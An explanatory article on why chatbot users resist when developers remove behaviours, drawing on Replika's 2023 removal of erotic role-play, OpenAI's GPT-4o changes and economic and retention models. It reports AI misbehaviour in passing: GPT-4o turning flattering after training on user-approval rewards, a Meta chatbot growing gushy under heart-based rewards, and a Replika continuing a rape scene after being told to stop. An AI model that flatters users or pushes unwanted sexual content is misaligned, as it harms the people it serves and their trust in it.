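# User backlash when chatbot developers remove behaviors their users were selected for

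## How a chatbot comes to have users who want it unchanged

In early February 2023, users of Replika, a companion chatbot app sold by Luka, found that it no longer took part in erotic role-play (ERP), in which user and chatbot act out sexual or romantic scenes in text. Vice reported at the time that some of the companions now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". ERP was part of a paid tier that cost about $70 a year, and many subscribers were distraught. People who like how a chatbot behaves tend to stay and others tend to leave, so a developer who later removes a behavior faces users who are there partly because of it. Their preferences may lock the developer in, or they may resist because they have grown attached, because nobody warned them, or because the replacement is worse.

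Such disputes have since spread beyond companion apps. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company's decision disrupted users' ongoing relationships with a chatbot. Several concern ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant.

### What a developer can change

A chatbot has several parts, and the developer can change each one separately. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation. Fine-tuning, which is further training on sample answers and ratings of answers, determines much of what users would call the chatbot's personality. The developer also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and may add separate filters that block or replace certain messages. If a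 product contains several models, a router picks which one answers. Routing causes the most trouble when it automatically sends a message to a different model from the one the user chose. The developer also decides who can use the chatbot, based on age, country, subscription or sign-up date.

These changes can take anywhere from hours to months. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, too flattering. OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of the model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

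Users don't see the models, filters and system prompts behind a chatbot. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. Fortune (2025) reported that when its successor, GPT-5, arrived in August 2025, many people thought it was a single model, although a router was choosing among several. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied Keep4o, a user movement named after its hashtag that opposed changes to GPT-4o and its retirement. Wu points out that people often have only the chatbot's answers to go by when they try to work out what a company has changed. They may therefore notice that the chatbot behaves differently but not be able to tell whether the cause is a stricter filter, a rewritten system prompt or a new model.

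De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, use the term "identity discontinuity" for the impression that a companion is no longer the same one. They draw on psychological research in which people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memories or desires. A companion that turns cold has therefore changed in the way that matters most to this judgment, even if it keeps its name and face. Vice reported that Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, later described the common thread in users' stories in similar terms: "your Replika changed, its personality was gone". Some ChatGPT users went further and identified their companion with the model itself. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes one who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's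 not Rui."

### How users' behavior reaches the developer

The plainest signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Companies also run A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a chatbot and compare the results; OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Another signal is retention, the share of users who still use the chatbot after a set time. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the chatbot company Chai Research, describes retention as the overall metric that commercial operators often try to optimize, typically on the thirtieth day after a user's first conversation. Revenue is also a signal. Replika had 250,000 paying subscribers among 2 million users in March 2023, according to Tong's *What happens when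 your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, so one user in eight supplied all of its subscription income.

These signals come from current users, and mostly from people who have used the product for some time. The retained population is the group still using a product at a given time. Selection by retention is a change in the make-up of this group that happens because some kinds of users stay more often than others. It can happen without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that 1,000 people try a flirtatious chatbot and 300 of them like the flirting. Each month, 80% of the remaining users who like the flirting stay, compared with 50% of the remaining others. Users who like the flirting make up 30% of the total at the start, 64% after three months and 88% after six. A developer who polls its users in month six will find that a large majority support the flirting, although 70% of the people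 who ever tried the product did not like it.

Limited data from real users point this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work at Meta, studied heart reactions to Meta AI. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of messages given a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. Hearts tended to cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what the team calls "AI bonding". But users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so someone with a rate ten points higher would be very unusual, and the correlation doesn't show whether such people came looking for warmth or simply had a good first day.

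Chatbot builders have at times treated returning users as a source of error. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018), about a chatbot for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, describes discarding the scores of anyone who had already rated the system once, because a good earlier experience could raise the next score. A company that wants to please its present customers has less reason to exclude those scores.

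### From signal to reward

Developers can use the same signals in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Users cannot rate every answer produced in training, so a developer can first train a second program, called a reward model, on past conversations to predict how likely a user is to approve of an answer.

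Han and colleagues used a million examples from Meta AI to train a reward model that estimated how likely a user was to react to a response with a heart. They then trained a chatbot on that estimate and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly", and when training favored hearts too strongly, it began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

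Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even an appropriate one, and the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. When a developer removes a behavior, users who ask for it often get a refusal. Training on a reward based on hearts can therefore work against the removal, so another reward is needed to maintain it.

A reward can also steer a chatbot without retraining it. In Chai's basic setup the model drafted four replies to each message, and the reward model scored each one:

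R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far)

The app scored draft replies by predicting whether the user would respond in the desired way, for instance by continuing to talk, and sent the draft with the highest score. Compared with retention in a version without a reward model, retention on day 30 was 12% higher when the reward model predicted whether the user would continue, 25% higher when it predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and 30% higher when it predicted both. The reward for continuing lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least, so "engagement" is not a single quantity. Irvine and colleagues left the full loop, in which new conversations repeatedly retrain the model, to future work.

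Feedback can also shape routing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models and how often they prefer one response to another.

### Why people resist a removal

When a company withdraws a behavior and users protest, at least four explanations are available, and they predict different things.

Selection means that these users came or stayed for the behavior, while people who were indifferent to it left. Testing this requires data on the people who left. If a developer recorded users' tastes on their first day, the tastes of those who stayed should already have differed from the tastes of those who quit. Recent arrivals who came for the behavior should object to its removal about as strongly as long-time users, and a rival chatbot with the same behavior should satisfy both groups.

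Attachment is a bond with a particular chatbot that grows through use, whatever first drew the user to it. If attachment explains resistance to changes, that resistance should rise with time spent using the chatbot, even among people whose tastes were alike at the start, and a rival with the same behavior should be a poor substitute. A link between length of use and resistance is weak evidence of attachment, because the people who liked the chatbot best from the outset also tend to have used it longest. A clean test, though an uncomfortable one to run, would assign people at random to longer or shorter use and then take the behavior away.

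Other users object to losing the choice. They might have accepted the same change if the company had asked them, and some may hardly have used what they are defending. If this is the main grievance, protest should fall sharply once the old version becomes optional, even if few people go back to it. Companies sometimes offer this option as legacy access, which lets some existing users keep an old model or behavior after it is withdrawn from others. Luka did this for Replika accounts created before February 1, 2023. But legacy access also satisfies devoted or attached users, so a drop in protest is only weak evidence that people mainly wanted the choice. The number of people who take up legacy access and keep using it is more informative.

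The replacement may also just be worse. If so, people who have used neither version should prefer the old one in a blind comparison, and complaints should fade as the developer improves the new one, even if the old one never returns. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested one form of this complaint, that GPT-4o's successors were "cold", and its authors knew of no earlier published study that had measured it.

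Most of the evidence so far comes from protest posts, which can help distinguish some of these explanations better than others. Lai examined 1,482 posts from August 2025. Language about rights appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of those that did not. The difference in language about grief and friendship was small enough to be due to chance. Objecting to a lost choice therefore seems distinct from attachment, at least in what people write, though the posts came from only 381 accounts and the measure relies on matching words.

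In Wu's larger collection, 22,879 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and nearly two thirds of them gave two reasons. Trust or the relationship was cited in 37%, the style or quality of the answers in 31%, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equivalent in 28%. None of Wu's categories captures selection, and probably none could, because a person can report loving a chatbot but can't know how many others tried it, disliked the same trait and left. The companies have the records that would show this.

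### Two kinds of lock-in

Product lock-in occurs when a developer keeps or restores a behavior because removing it would drive away too many current users or lose too much revenue. Training lock-in occurs when a developer's training pushes later models towards a behavior because the feedback comes from users who stayed for it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. To establish product lock-in, a researcher has to identify a decision and the reason for it, such as a wave of cancellations or an internal forecast of lost income. To establish training lock-in, a researcher has to find out who gave the feedback, which reward it contributed to, and whether the next model moved further towards the behavior than it would have with feedback from everyone who tried the product.

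Luka's decision to restore erotic roleplay for older accounts was a product decision, so it isn't evidence of how the company trained later models. It establishes product lock-in only if Luka did it for fear of losing those customers.

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is nearly the reverse case. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, which it believes probably helped tip the model towards agreeing with people. Users in its A/B test seemed to like the result, but OpenAI was still able to withdraw the update, and did so within days. It is harder to say whether this was the start of training lock-in, because complete newcomers might have given the same ratings. In its first account, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

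The main disputes, in order of date, are these:

- **February 2023:** Luka removes erotic role-play from Replika.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT.
- **September 2025:** OpenAI confirms that it routes some sensitive conversations to other models.
- **November 2025:** Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, closes open-ended chat (free conversation without a fixed story or task) to users under 18.
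- **February 2026:** OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

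## What earlier theory predicted about retained users

Economists have studied which dissatisfied customers leave and which complain since at least 1970. Between 2018 and 2022, computer scientists worked out what can happen when a company repeatedly retrains a model on the users who remain.

### Who leaves and who protests

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when a product gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the company sees sales fall without an explanation. Customers who complain give a reason, but complaining takes effort, and people tend to do it only if they think it might work and would rather not leave.

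The customers who care most about quality lose the most when it declines. If a good substitute exists, Hirschman expected them to leave first, and the company then loses the people best able to tell it what went wrong. If there is no good substitute, they have the strongest reason to stay and push for change. In his account, loyalty makes customers stay longer with the worse product even when they could leave, and they spend that time trying to get the old one back. The most attached users therefore protest loudest because they have lost the most and are the slowest to leave.

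Hirschman made a similar point about political parties. A party might seem free to ignore voters at its far end, who have no better party to switch to, but he thought they would put all their energy into influencing it. They could then pull it away from moderates, who he thought would leave quietly. People who dislike how a chatbot behaves may also leave quietly.

Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested Hirschman's argument using tweets to major US airlines. People tweeted more at an airline when its punctuality got worse, especially in markets where it operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to answer tweets from customers in those markets, even though these customers could less easily leave. Gans and colleagues treat complaints as part of a continuing relationship that both sides have reason to maintain.

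More competition could raise or lower the number of complaints, because a rival gives unhappy customers somewhere to go but also gives their complaints more force. Beard, Macher and Mayo found in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* that theory alone does not settle the relationship between complaints and industry structure. Their data on local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture.

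A late flight is worse for everyone on board, but removing a chatbot's behavior makes the product worse for some users and better for others. The amount of protest is also a poor predictor of how many users will leave, because users who protest when they have no alternative may leave without complaining once they have one.

### Reasons to resist that need no selection

Some users would resist the removal of a behavior even if nobody had ever left the product. One reason is switching costs, meaning whatever a customer has to give up or redo to move to a rival. For a chatbot, they include the unused part of a subscription, a long conversation history and the time spent learning which instructions get good answers. Someone with high switching costs may prefer a rival and still stay, so high retention does not prove that people like what they are using. If the developer then removes a behavior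 these users did like, they cannot easily leave and have good reason to complain.

Another reason is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In experiments published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to half of the participants. The typical owner wanted about twice as much for a mug as the typical non-owner would pay. The experimenters handed out the mugs arbitrarily, so the owners had not been selected for liking mugs. Chatbot users may likewise object to losing a behavior more strongly than they would have asked for it. People who join after the removal never had the behavior, so they should mind much less.

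### An equation for who stays

To describe selection by retention, a model needs at least two kinds of user. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, built one to study why a service such as speech recognition can get steadily worse for people with a minority accent. Their central equation, in slightly simplified notation, is:

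N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) × ν(R_k(θ_t)) + b_k

- N_k(t) is the expected number of users from group k in period t.
- θ_t is the model that the company runs in that period.
- R_k(θ_t) is the group's risk, meaning the average loss that its members suffer from that model. Loss is a score that rises as the model serves the user worse.
- ν is the retention function. It turns the risk into the fraction of the group that stays for the next period, and it falls whenever the risk rises.
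- b_k is the number of new users from the group in each period. It does not depend on the model.

Dividing N_k by the total number of users gives the group's share of the data on which the company trains its next model.

What counts as a loss depends on the product. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) uses similar dynamics and suggests measuring loss by average error for speaker verification and by the rejection rate for loan applications, where people stay if the lender approves them. When a chatbot has stopped doing something, refusals are a natural equivalent of rejected loans.

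If a group's retention rate ν_k stays constant, the group settles at b_k / (1 − ν_k) users, which is the number of newcomers per period multiplied by the average number of periods each one stays. The average stay is 20 months with monthly retention of 95% and five months with 80%, so a newcomer from a group with 95% retention adds four times as much to the long-run user base as one from a group with 80%. A minority of newcomers can therefore become a majority of current users. If they are one newcomer in ten, this requires them to stay more than nine times as long as the others on average.

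In this theory, retention changes over time because the company retrains on the users who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example in which half of the users want the answer −1 and half want +1. The company's model is a single number, set to minimize the average squared distance from what its users want. While the groups are equal, that number is 0 and everyone is equally dissatisfied. If the −1 group gains a slight lead by chance, the best number drops a little below 0. That group is then better served, so fewer of its members leave, while more of the +1 group do. With the example's retention function, ν = e^(−R), and equal numbers of newcomers, a small lead grows by about 10% per round at first. Eventually the model serves only one group, even though the company never preferred either.

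The researchers also simulated a classification task with two groups of 1,000 users each and similar accuracy for both. After 500 rounds, almost all the data came from one group.

The researchers have more limited evidence from real people. They trained text autocomplete systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, then had 1,000 online workers each retype ten tweets and say whether they would keep using the system. A live experiment would have cost too much, so they simulated what would happen over time. The retention rates are therefore based on what people said after a short task.

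Hashimoto and colleagues also tried a remedy, a training method that gives extra weight to the cases the model handles worst. In the autocomplete test, it raised the minority group's stated retention from 0.7 to 0.85. A chatbot developer could use this method to protect users whose feedback counts for little in an average, but it cannot give extra weight to people who have already left and have no recent data.

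In the equation, product lock-in can arise from changes in N_k alone, but training lock-in also requires θ to change in response to the people who stayed.

### When retraining stops changing the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this kind of loop in a more general form. A prediction is performative if acting on it affects the outcome that it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, and the higher rate makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using model θ. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if:

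θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ_PS)

Here ℓ is the loss, Z is an item of data and E is the average. On the data that its own use produces, no other model does better than a stable one, so a company that retrains it gets the same model back. A performatively optimal model meets a different condition:

θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

In this version, each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. If μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the shift, the stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 0.25 and the optimal one is about 0.33.

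A chatbot company could be in the same position. Its current users may prefer the present model to every alternative it shows them, and retraining on their feedback may change nothing. A different model might still have done better by the company's own measure by attracting and keeping different people, but tests on current users would not reveal this.

Retraining need not settle down at all. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which a company fits a model, the data shift in response, and the company has to retrain while running a model that is no longer the best one. An earlier review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives a condition under which the cycle ends:

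ε < γ/β

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is a limit on how fast the loss's slope can change. If the condition holds, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining reaches it from any starting point, so an accident in the product's early history could not determine where the company ends up. History can matter only if the data respond strongly to the model or depend on earlier models as well as the current one.

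Perdomo and colleagues rule out the second possibility by assuming that the same model produces the same data whenever a company uses it. That assumption does not fit a chatbot whose critics left a year ago, because its users are no longer the ones it had at launch. Some later work lets the data depend on the past, but Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, point out that this work mostly concerns people who alter their own data to get a better result. They modeled people who can leave one provider for another.

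In one version of Dean and colleagues' model, each group of users gradually spends more of its time with the providers that serve it best, and each provider adjusts its service to suit its current users. Under fairly general conditions, the outcomes that survive small disturbances nearly always have each group using only the provider it prefers. A group can remain divided between two providers only if both serve it equally well and neither could serve it better, and a tiny change is enough to upset that balance. Dean and colleagues mention language models as a possible case. If one is good at creative writing and another at homework questions, each may receive more and more of the requests it already handles well. The model can also include an option that never changes, to represent people who use no provider.

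If one company drops a behavior while a rival keeps it, users who want it should move to the rival, and the first company's remaining users will have little interest in getting it back. Lock-in can therefore keep a removal in place as well as prevent one. Dean and colleagues show that this sorting never makes users worse off on average, but some groups can lose, and the final arrangement can be far worse than the best possible one.

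### A worked example

In an invented example, a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 want some behavior B. While the chatbot has B, 95% of the users who want it and 80% of the others stay each month. If no new users arrive, about 540 who want B and 618 others remain after 12 months, so the share who want B has grown from 10% to 47%.

Suppose that removing B changes monthly retention to 60% for users who want B and 85% for everyone else. The developer tests the removal by comparing how many users each version keeps for another month. The version without B keeps 100 more users than the version with B if the test is run at the start, but about 158 fewer if it is run after a year.

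Removing B makes users who want it 35 percentage points less likely to stay and other users 5 points more likely. Removal therefore keeps more users overall only while the others outnumber those who want B by more than seven to one. The ratio is nine to one at the start and drops below seven to one in the second month.

New users slow the change but do not prevent it. If 1,000 people join every month and 100 of them want B, the number of users who want B eventually settles at 2,000 and the number who do not settles at 4,500. If the developer removes B and leaves it out for long enough, those numbers settle at 250 and 6,000. The table shows how many existing users each version would keep for one more month.

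| Situation | Want B | Do not want B | Share who want B | Kept with B | Kept without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 8,150 | 8,250 |
| After 12 months, no arrivals | 540 | 618 | 47% | 1,008 | 850 |
| Steady arrivals, B in place | 2,000 | 4,500 | 31% | 5,500 | 5,025 |
| Steady arrivals, B long gone | 250 | 6,000 | 4% | 5,038 | 5,250 |

The last two rows describe the same product with the same supply of newcomers. A developer that has B loses users in the next month by removing it, and a developer that removed B long ago loses users by bringing it back. In both cases, a one-month test favors leaving the product unchanged.

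The test is also a poor guide to how many users the developer loses in the long run. The developer has 475 fewer users in the first month after the removal and about 806 fewer in the fourth, which is the lowest point. The number of users then rises, because newcomers who do not want B now stay longer. It settles at 6,250, only 250 below the original 6,500.

### What the models leave out

These models assume that users' tastes never change. Suppose instead that, in the steady-arrivals example with B in place, 2% of the users who do not want B come to want it each month, 78% stay without wanting it, and 20% leave. The share of users who want B then settles at 47% instead of 31%. Selection alone also produced a 47% share after a year without arrivals, so a developer who only counts B's supporters cannot tell whether they arrived wanting B or came to want it through use.

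The model assumes a fixed number of new users. In practice, removing B might attract people whom B had put off, and a test on current users cannot detect them. In the example, 38 more newcomers a month who do not want B, about 4% more than before, would make up for the long-run loss of 250 users.

The models also give every user equal weight. If each person who wants B brings in three times as much money as anyone else, the long-run loss from removing B is 4% of users but 36% of revenue. A small group of paying subscribers could therefore make removing B too costly for a developer, even where the loss of users would be small.

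The models also leave out laws and courts, which can force a developer to remove a behavior regardless of what its users want. They don't include organized protest either. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each user decides independently whether to stay, and Dean and colleagues leave the influence of social networks to future work. Hirschman's theory covers protest but has no equation for how the mix of users changes.

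The theories lead to four predictions that the cases can test:

1. The longer a behavior has been in a product, the more users the developer should lose at first by removing it. It should be most likely to back down where the people who want the behavior provide a large share of its users or revenue.
2. Users should leave fairly quietly if a rival offers the same behavior, and stay and protest if none does. The loudest protest may therefore come with a modest loss of users.
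3. If the developer holds out, the loss of users should level off and the pressure to restore the behavior should fade as newcomers replace those who left. Lasting protest from people who stayed would suggest attachment, loss aversion or a worse replacement.
4. If the developer trains on feedback from the users who stayed, later models should show more of the behavior unless another reward counteracts it. A successor with clearly less of the behavior would be evidence against training lock-in.

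## Replika removes erotic role-play, 2023

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types, went through a similar dispute in April 2021. OpenAI, which supplied the model, found that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children, and the game's developer, Latitude, added a content filter. The filter also caught harmless stories, and Wired reported that players could set it off by mentioning an eight-year-old laptop. Players also objected that Latitude's staff could read the private stories the filter flagged. Some canceled their subscriptions, and a group of players built NovelAI, a rival without such a filter, which opened that June. The number of players who switched to it is not public.

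Someone who left AI Dungeon could carry on writing elsewhere. Replika, by contrast, gave each user a single companion with its own name and avatar, and users paid largely for their relationship with it.

### How Replika gathered its users

Kuyda told Tong that the app was originally meant to bring back a friend she had lost. By 2023 it was a companion that anyone could chat with for free. Besides the annual plan, Luka sold the paid tier for $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Subscribers could make their Replika a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and also got voice calls and virtual reality. Luka described the spouse setting as a chance to "exchange vows and roleplay married life".

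In 2022, De Freitas and a colleague published an estimate that roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. This is hard to reconcile with the subscription figures, because only one user in eight paid and only paying users had access to the romantic settings. Either the estimate describes subscribers, or many people had romances in the free version without choosing a romantic setting. The second explanation is quite possible, since in January 2023 users complained to Vice, and in dozens of one-star app-store reviews, that their Replikas were making sexual advances in the free version.

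Luka had also advertised Replika's sexual features. Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023) describes ads that showed lonely people and implied they could find sexual fulfillment by paying for role-play or "spicy selfies", suggestive pictures of the companion. Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that sexting was part of the business model and that the company promoted it more after seeing that it could raise subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this. She said that the company had briefly run such ads alongside a short experiment with selfies, that most of its advertising presented Replika as a helpful friend, and that customers had started having conversations the app wasn't built for. Rodichev had since started his own chatbot company, so neither was a neutral witness, but Luka did charge for the romantic settings and run the ads.

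These practices could have selected users in two ways. The ads may have attracted people who wanted sexual role-play, although De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika gained most of its customers through word of mouth. The unwanted advances may also have driven out people who disliked them, leaving those who didn't. One user told Vice that his Replika had tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop. Some users probably quit over such things, though a one-star review doesn't show that the reviewer left.

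Some users had grown attached to Replika before 2023. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) studied emotional dependence on Replika and the harm it could do, using 582 Reddit posts about mental health that users had written between 2017 and 2021. The advertising of early 2023 cannot explain the bonds those users described.

### Seven weeks without role-play

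On February 3, 2023, the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It objected that Replika gave children replies unsuitable for their age and that nothing stopped them from signing up, since a new user had to supply only a name, an email address and a gender. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

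Users soon noticed that their companions were refusing erotic role-play, although Luka had not announced a change. On February 3, a Reddit account that appeared to be Kuyda's said only that the sexual ads had stopped and that "the test was unfortunate". About a week later, Kuyda wrote that Luka had added "additional safety measures and filters to support more types of friendship and companionship", but she did not say what the filters blocked.

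Users had to work out for themselves what had changed. An administrator of a Facebook group said erotic role-play was over and claimed to have heard this from Luka. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines because so many people there were in distress. Around the middle of the month, some role-play seemed to come back. The chatbot on Vice's test account mostly deflected sexual requests on a Tuesday and suggested making out the next day. The selfies were still gone. Some subscribers reported getting refunds, while others stayed and pleaded with the company. One open letter said, "We need to know you care and that you want us as customers."

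In a March interview with Tong, Kuyda said that Replika no longer allowed adult content and now drew the line at "PG-13 romance". She said that neither the Italian order nor investors had anything to do with the change, and that she had felt she needed to set safety and ethical standards before anyone required them. De Freitas and colleagues instead describe the removal as a response to the order. The timing favors their account, because the removal came within days of the order. But the order applied to Italy and was mainly about minors, while the removal affected adult subscribers around the world, so even if the regulator prompted it, Luka chose how far to go.

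For seven weeks, Luka resisted users' demands to restore erotic role-play. On March 24, six days after Tong's article appeared, it offered everyone who had signed up before February 1 the option to return to their original Replika, including erotic role-play.

People who had joined later did not get the option and kept the filtered companion. For those who wanted romance, Luka developed a separate dating app, Blush, which it released that June. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 after a long investigation, and the app is still banned in Italy.

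### What had changed besides the sex

The effects of the removal are hard to isolate because other things may have influenced users at the same time. De Freitas and colleagues think Luka may have adjusted its filters several times after the first update, though they believe the first had the largest effect. Users were also sharing rumors that a much larger language model was coming. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, told Tong that he sometimes glimpsed the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again. He attributed this to updates to the code.

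Some of the complaints had little to do with sex. Users told Vice that their companions no longer seemed to remember who they were. Free users, who had never had official access to erotic role-play, also wrote that their Replika's personality had changed. If these reports are right, the update removed some warmth and familiarity as well as erotic role-play, and users may have been protesting the loss of either. Kuyda's later summary of their stories, that the companion's personality "was gone", suggests that they wanted more than the sexual scenes, although it was also the kinder way for a company to describe its customers.

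Identity discontinuity could explain why filtering one kind of message made the whole companion seem like someone else. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) proposes that users give the most weight to the features that distinguish their particular companion for them, such as its voice, its habits or the way it responds to them, rather than to how many features survive a change. A user might accept a new hairstyle and new skills but feel that the companion has gone once it stops responding to affection. In February 2023 the names, avatars and accounts stayed the same, but the companions treated users differently. Ru is writing about robots that people will live with for years and presents the idea as a conjecture for others to test.

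In a supplementary experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, participants judged that losing erotic role-play, or finding the companion cold, changed its identity more than losing its facial expressions did. The review article *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes another survey from the same project, of users shortly after the real update. Those who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed also reported more mourning and worse mental health. The cause could lie in either direction, because someone already grieving may be more likely to agree that the companion has gone.

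### How close users felt, and what they expected to mourn

De Freitas and colleagues have revised this research over several years. The latest version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, adds OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o. It combines forum posts with seven surveys totaling 1,452 people, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto en la* (2026). An earlier manuscript describes the Replika studies in more detail.

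One survey asked 101 Replika users about eight relationships, including those with a close friend, a close family member, a colleague, a stranger, a brand they often bought and their Replika. Participants rated how far they could count on each one when things went wrong and how satisfied they were with the relationship. They also chose one of seven drawings of two increasingly overlapping circles to show how close it felt. Replika scored above the close friend and all the others except the family member on all three measures.

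The researchers recruited these participants through four Reddit communities, including "replika_uncensored". At least 72% had a monthly subscription, a far larger share than among Replika users as a whole. Participants also felt about as close to their human colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which led the researchers to suggest that they might be more reclusive than most people. The team checked for bias by comparing the sample's demographics with those of another study, but comparing age or sex does little to show whether the most devoted users are more likely to answer surveys on fan forums. The ratings therefore describe a committed group and probably overstate how strongly the average user felt.

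In another survey, 120 users imagined that their Replika had ceased to exist, and then imagined the same of six other things, including a pet, a car and a favorite app. They rated on 100-point scales whether they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. Replika averaged 64 and a favorite brand 47. Only the pet, at 75, scored higher than Replika.

The survey also asked about disappointment and frustration, partly so that people who were merely annoyed could report it. On that scale Replika scored about the same as a favorite app (74.9 and 75.4), and neither the car nor a favorite game character differed significantly from Replika. Users expected to be about as annoyed at losing the app as at losing the companion, but they expected to mourn the companion more. This is some of the better evidence that attachment is involved as well as ordinary dissatisfaction.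 However, users were predicting their feelings, and people can be poor at that. Luka's chief executive also helped the researchers recruit participants through the company's official forum and chat server, which angry former users are less likely to read.

### What happened on the forums

To study the removal, De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 posts that 3,784 accounts made in January and February 2023 in Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. A program trained on tweets classified each post as positive, negative or neutral.

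| Posts per day | January 1 to February 2 | February 3 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative | 23 | 141 |
| Positive | 24 | 60 |

Negative posts rose about sixfold, but total posts rose fourfold, so the negative share rose only from about 25% to 38%. It stayed above its earlier level on every day but one until the data ended on February 28.

To check whether this was a seasonal pattern, the researchers made the same comparison around February 3, 2022. The average daily share of negative posts fell by one percentage point that year and rose by 11 in 2023. They also looked at an ordinary product update, Ask Replika, from June 2023, after which the share fell by four points. These comparisons are evidence against a seasonal pattern or a usual reaction to updates. They don't separate the effect of losing role-play from the effects of the lack of warning, the company's silence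 and the news from Italy, which all came at the same time.

The version published in 2026 shows a larger rise in negative posts. It covers the 30 days on either side of the update and uses a language model to classify the posts, 350 of which two of its authors checked by hand. Harvard Gazette gives the negative share as 13% before the update and 38% after. The level after the update is the same as in the manuscript, but the starting level is about half as high, so the estimated rise nearly doubles. Both methods show an increase, but its size depends on how a program decides that a post is negative, so it would be unwise to rely on either estimate.

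A second program sorted the posts by emotion. Before the update, joy was more common than anger, disgust or sadness. Afterwards, sadness was the most common, at about 43 posts a day, though its lead over anger could be due to chance. Joyful posts also increased. The researchers read them and found jokes about the companions' erratic behavior, tips for getting around the filter and fond memories of the time before the update.

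They also read 100 of the posts that the program had labeled sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness outright, 60 connected it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 connected it to losing the Replika altogether. The label was wrong, or at least debatable, about a third of the time, but most of the real sadness concerned the companion.

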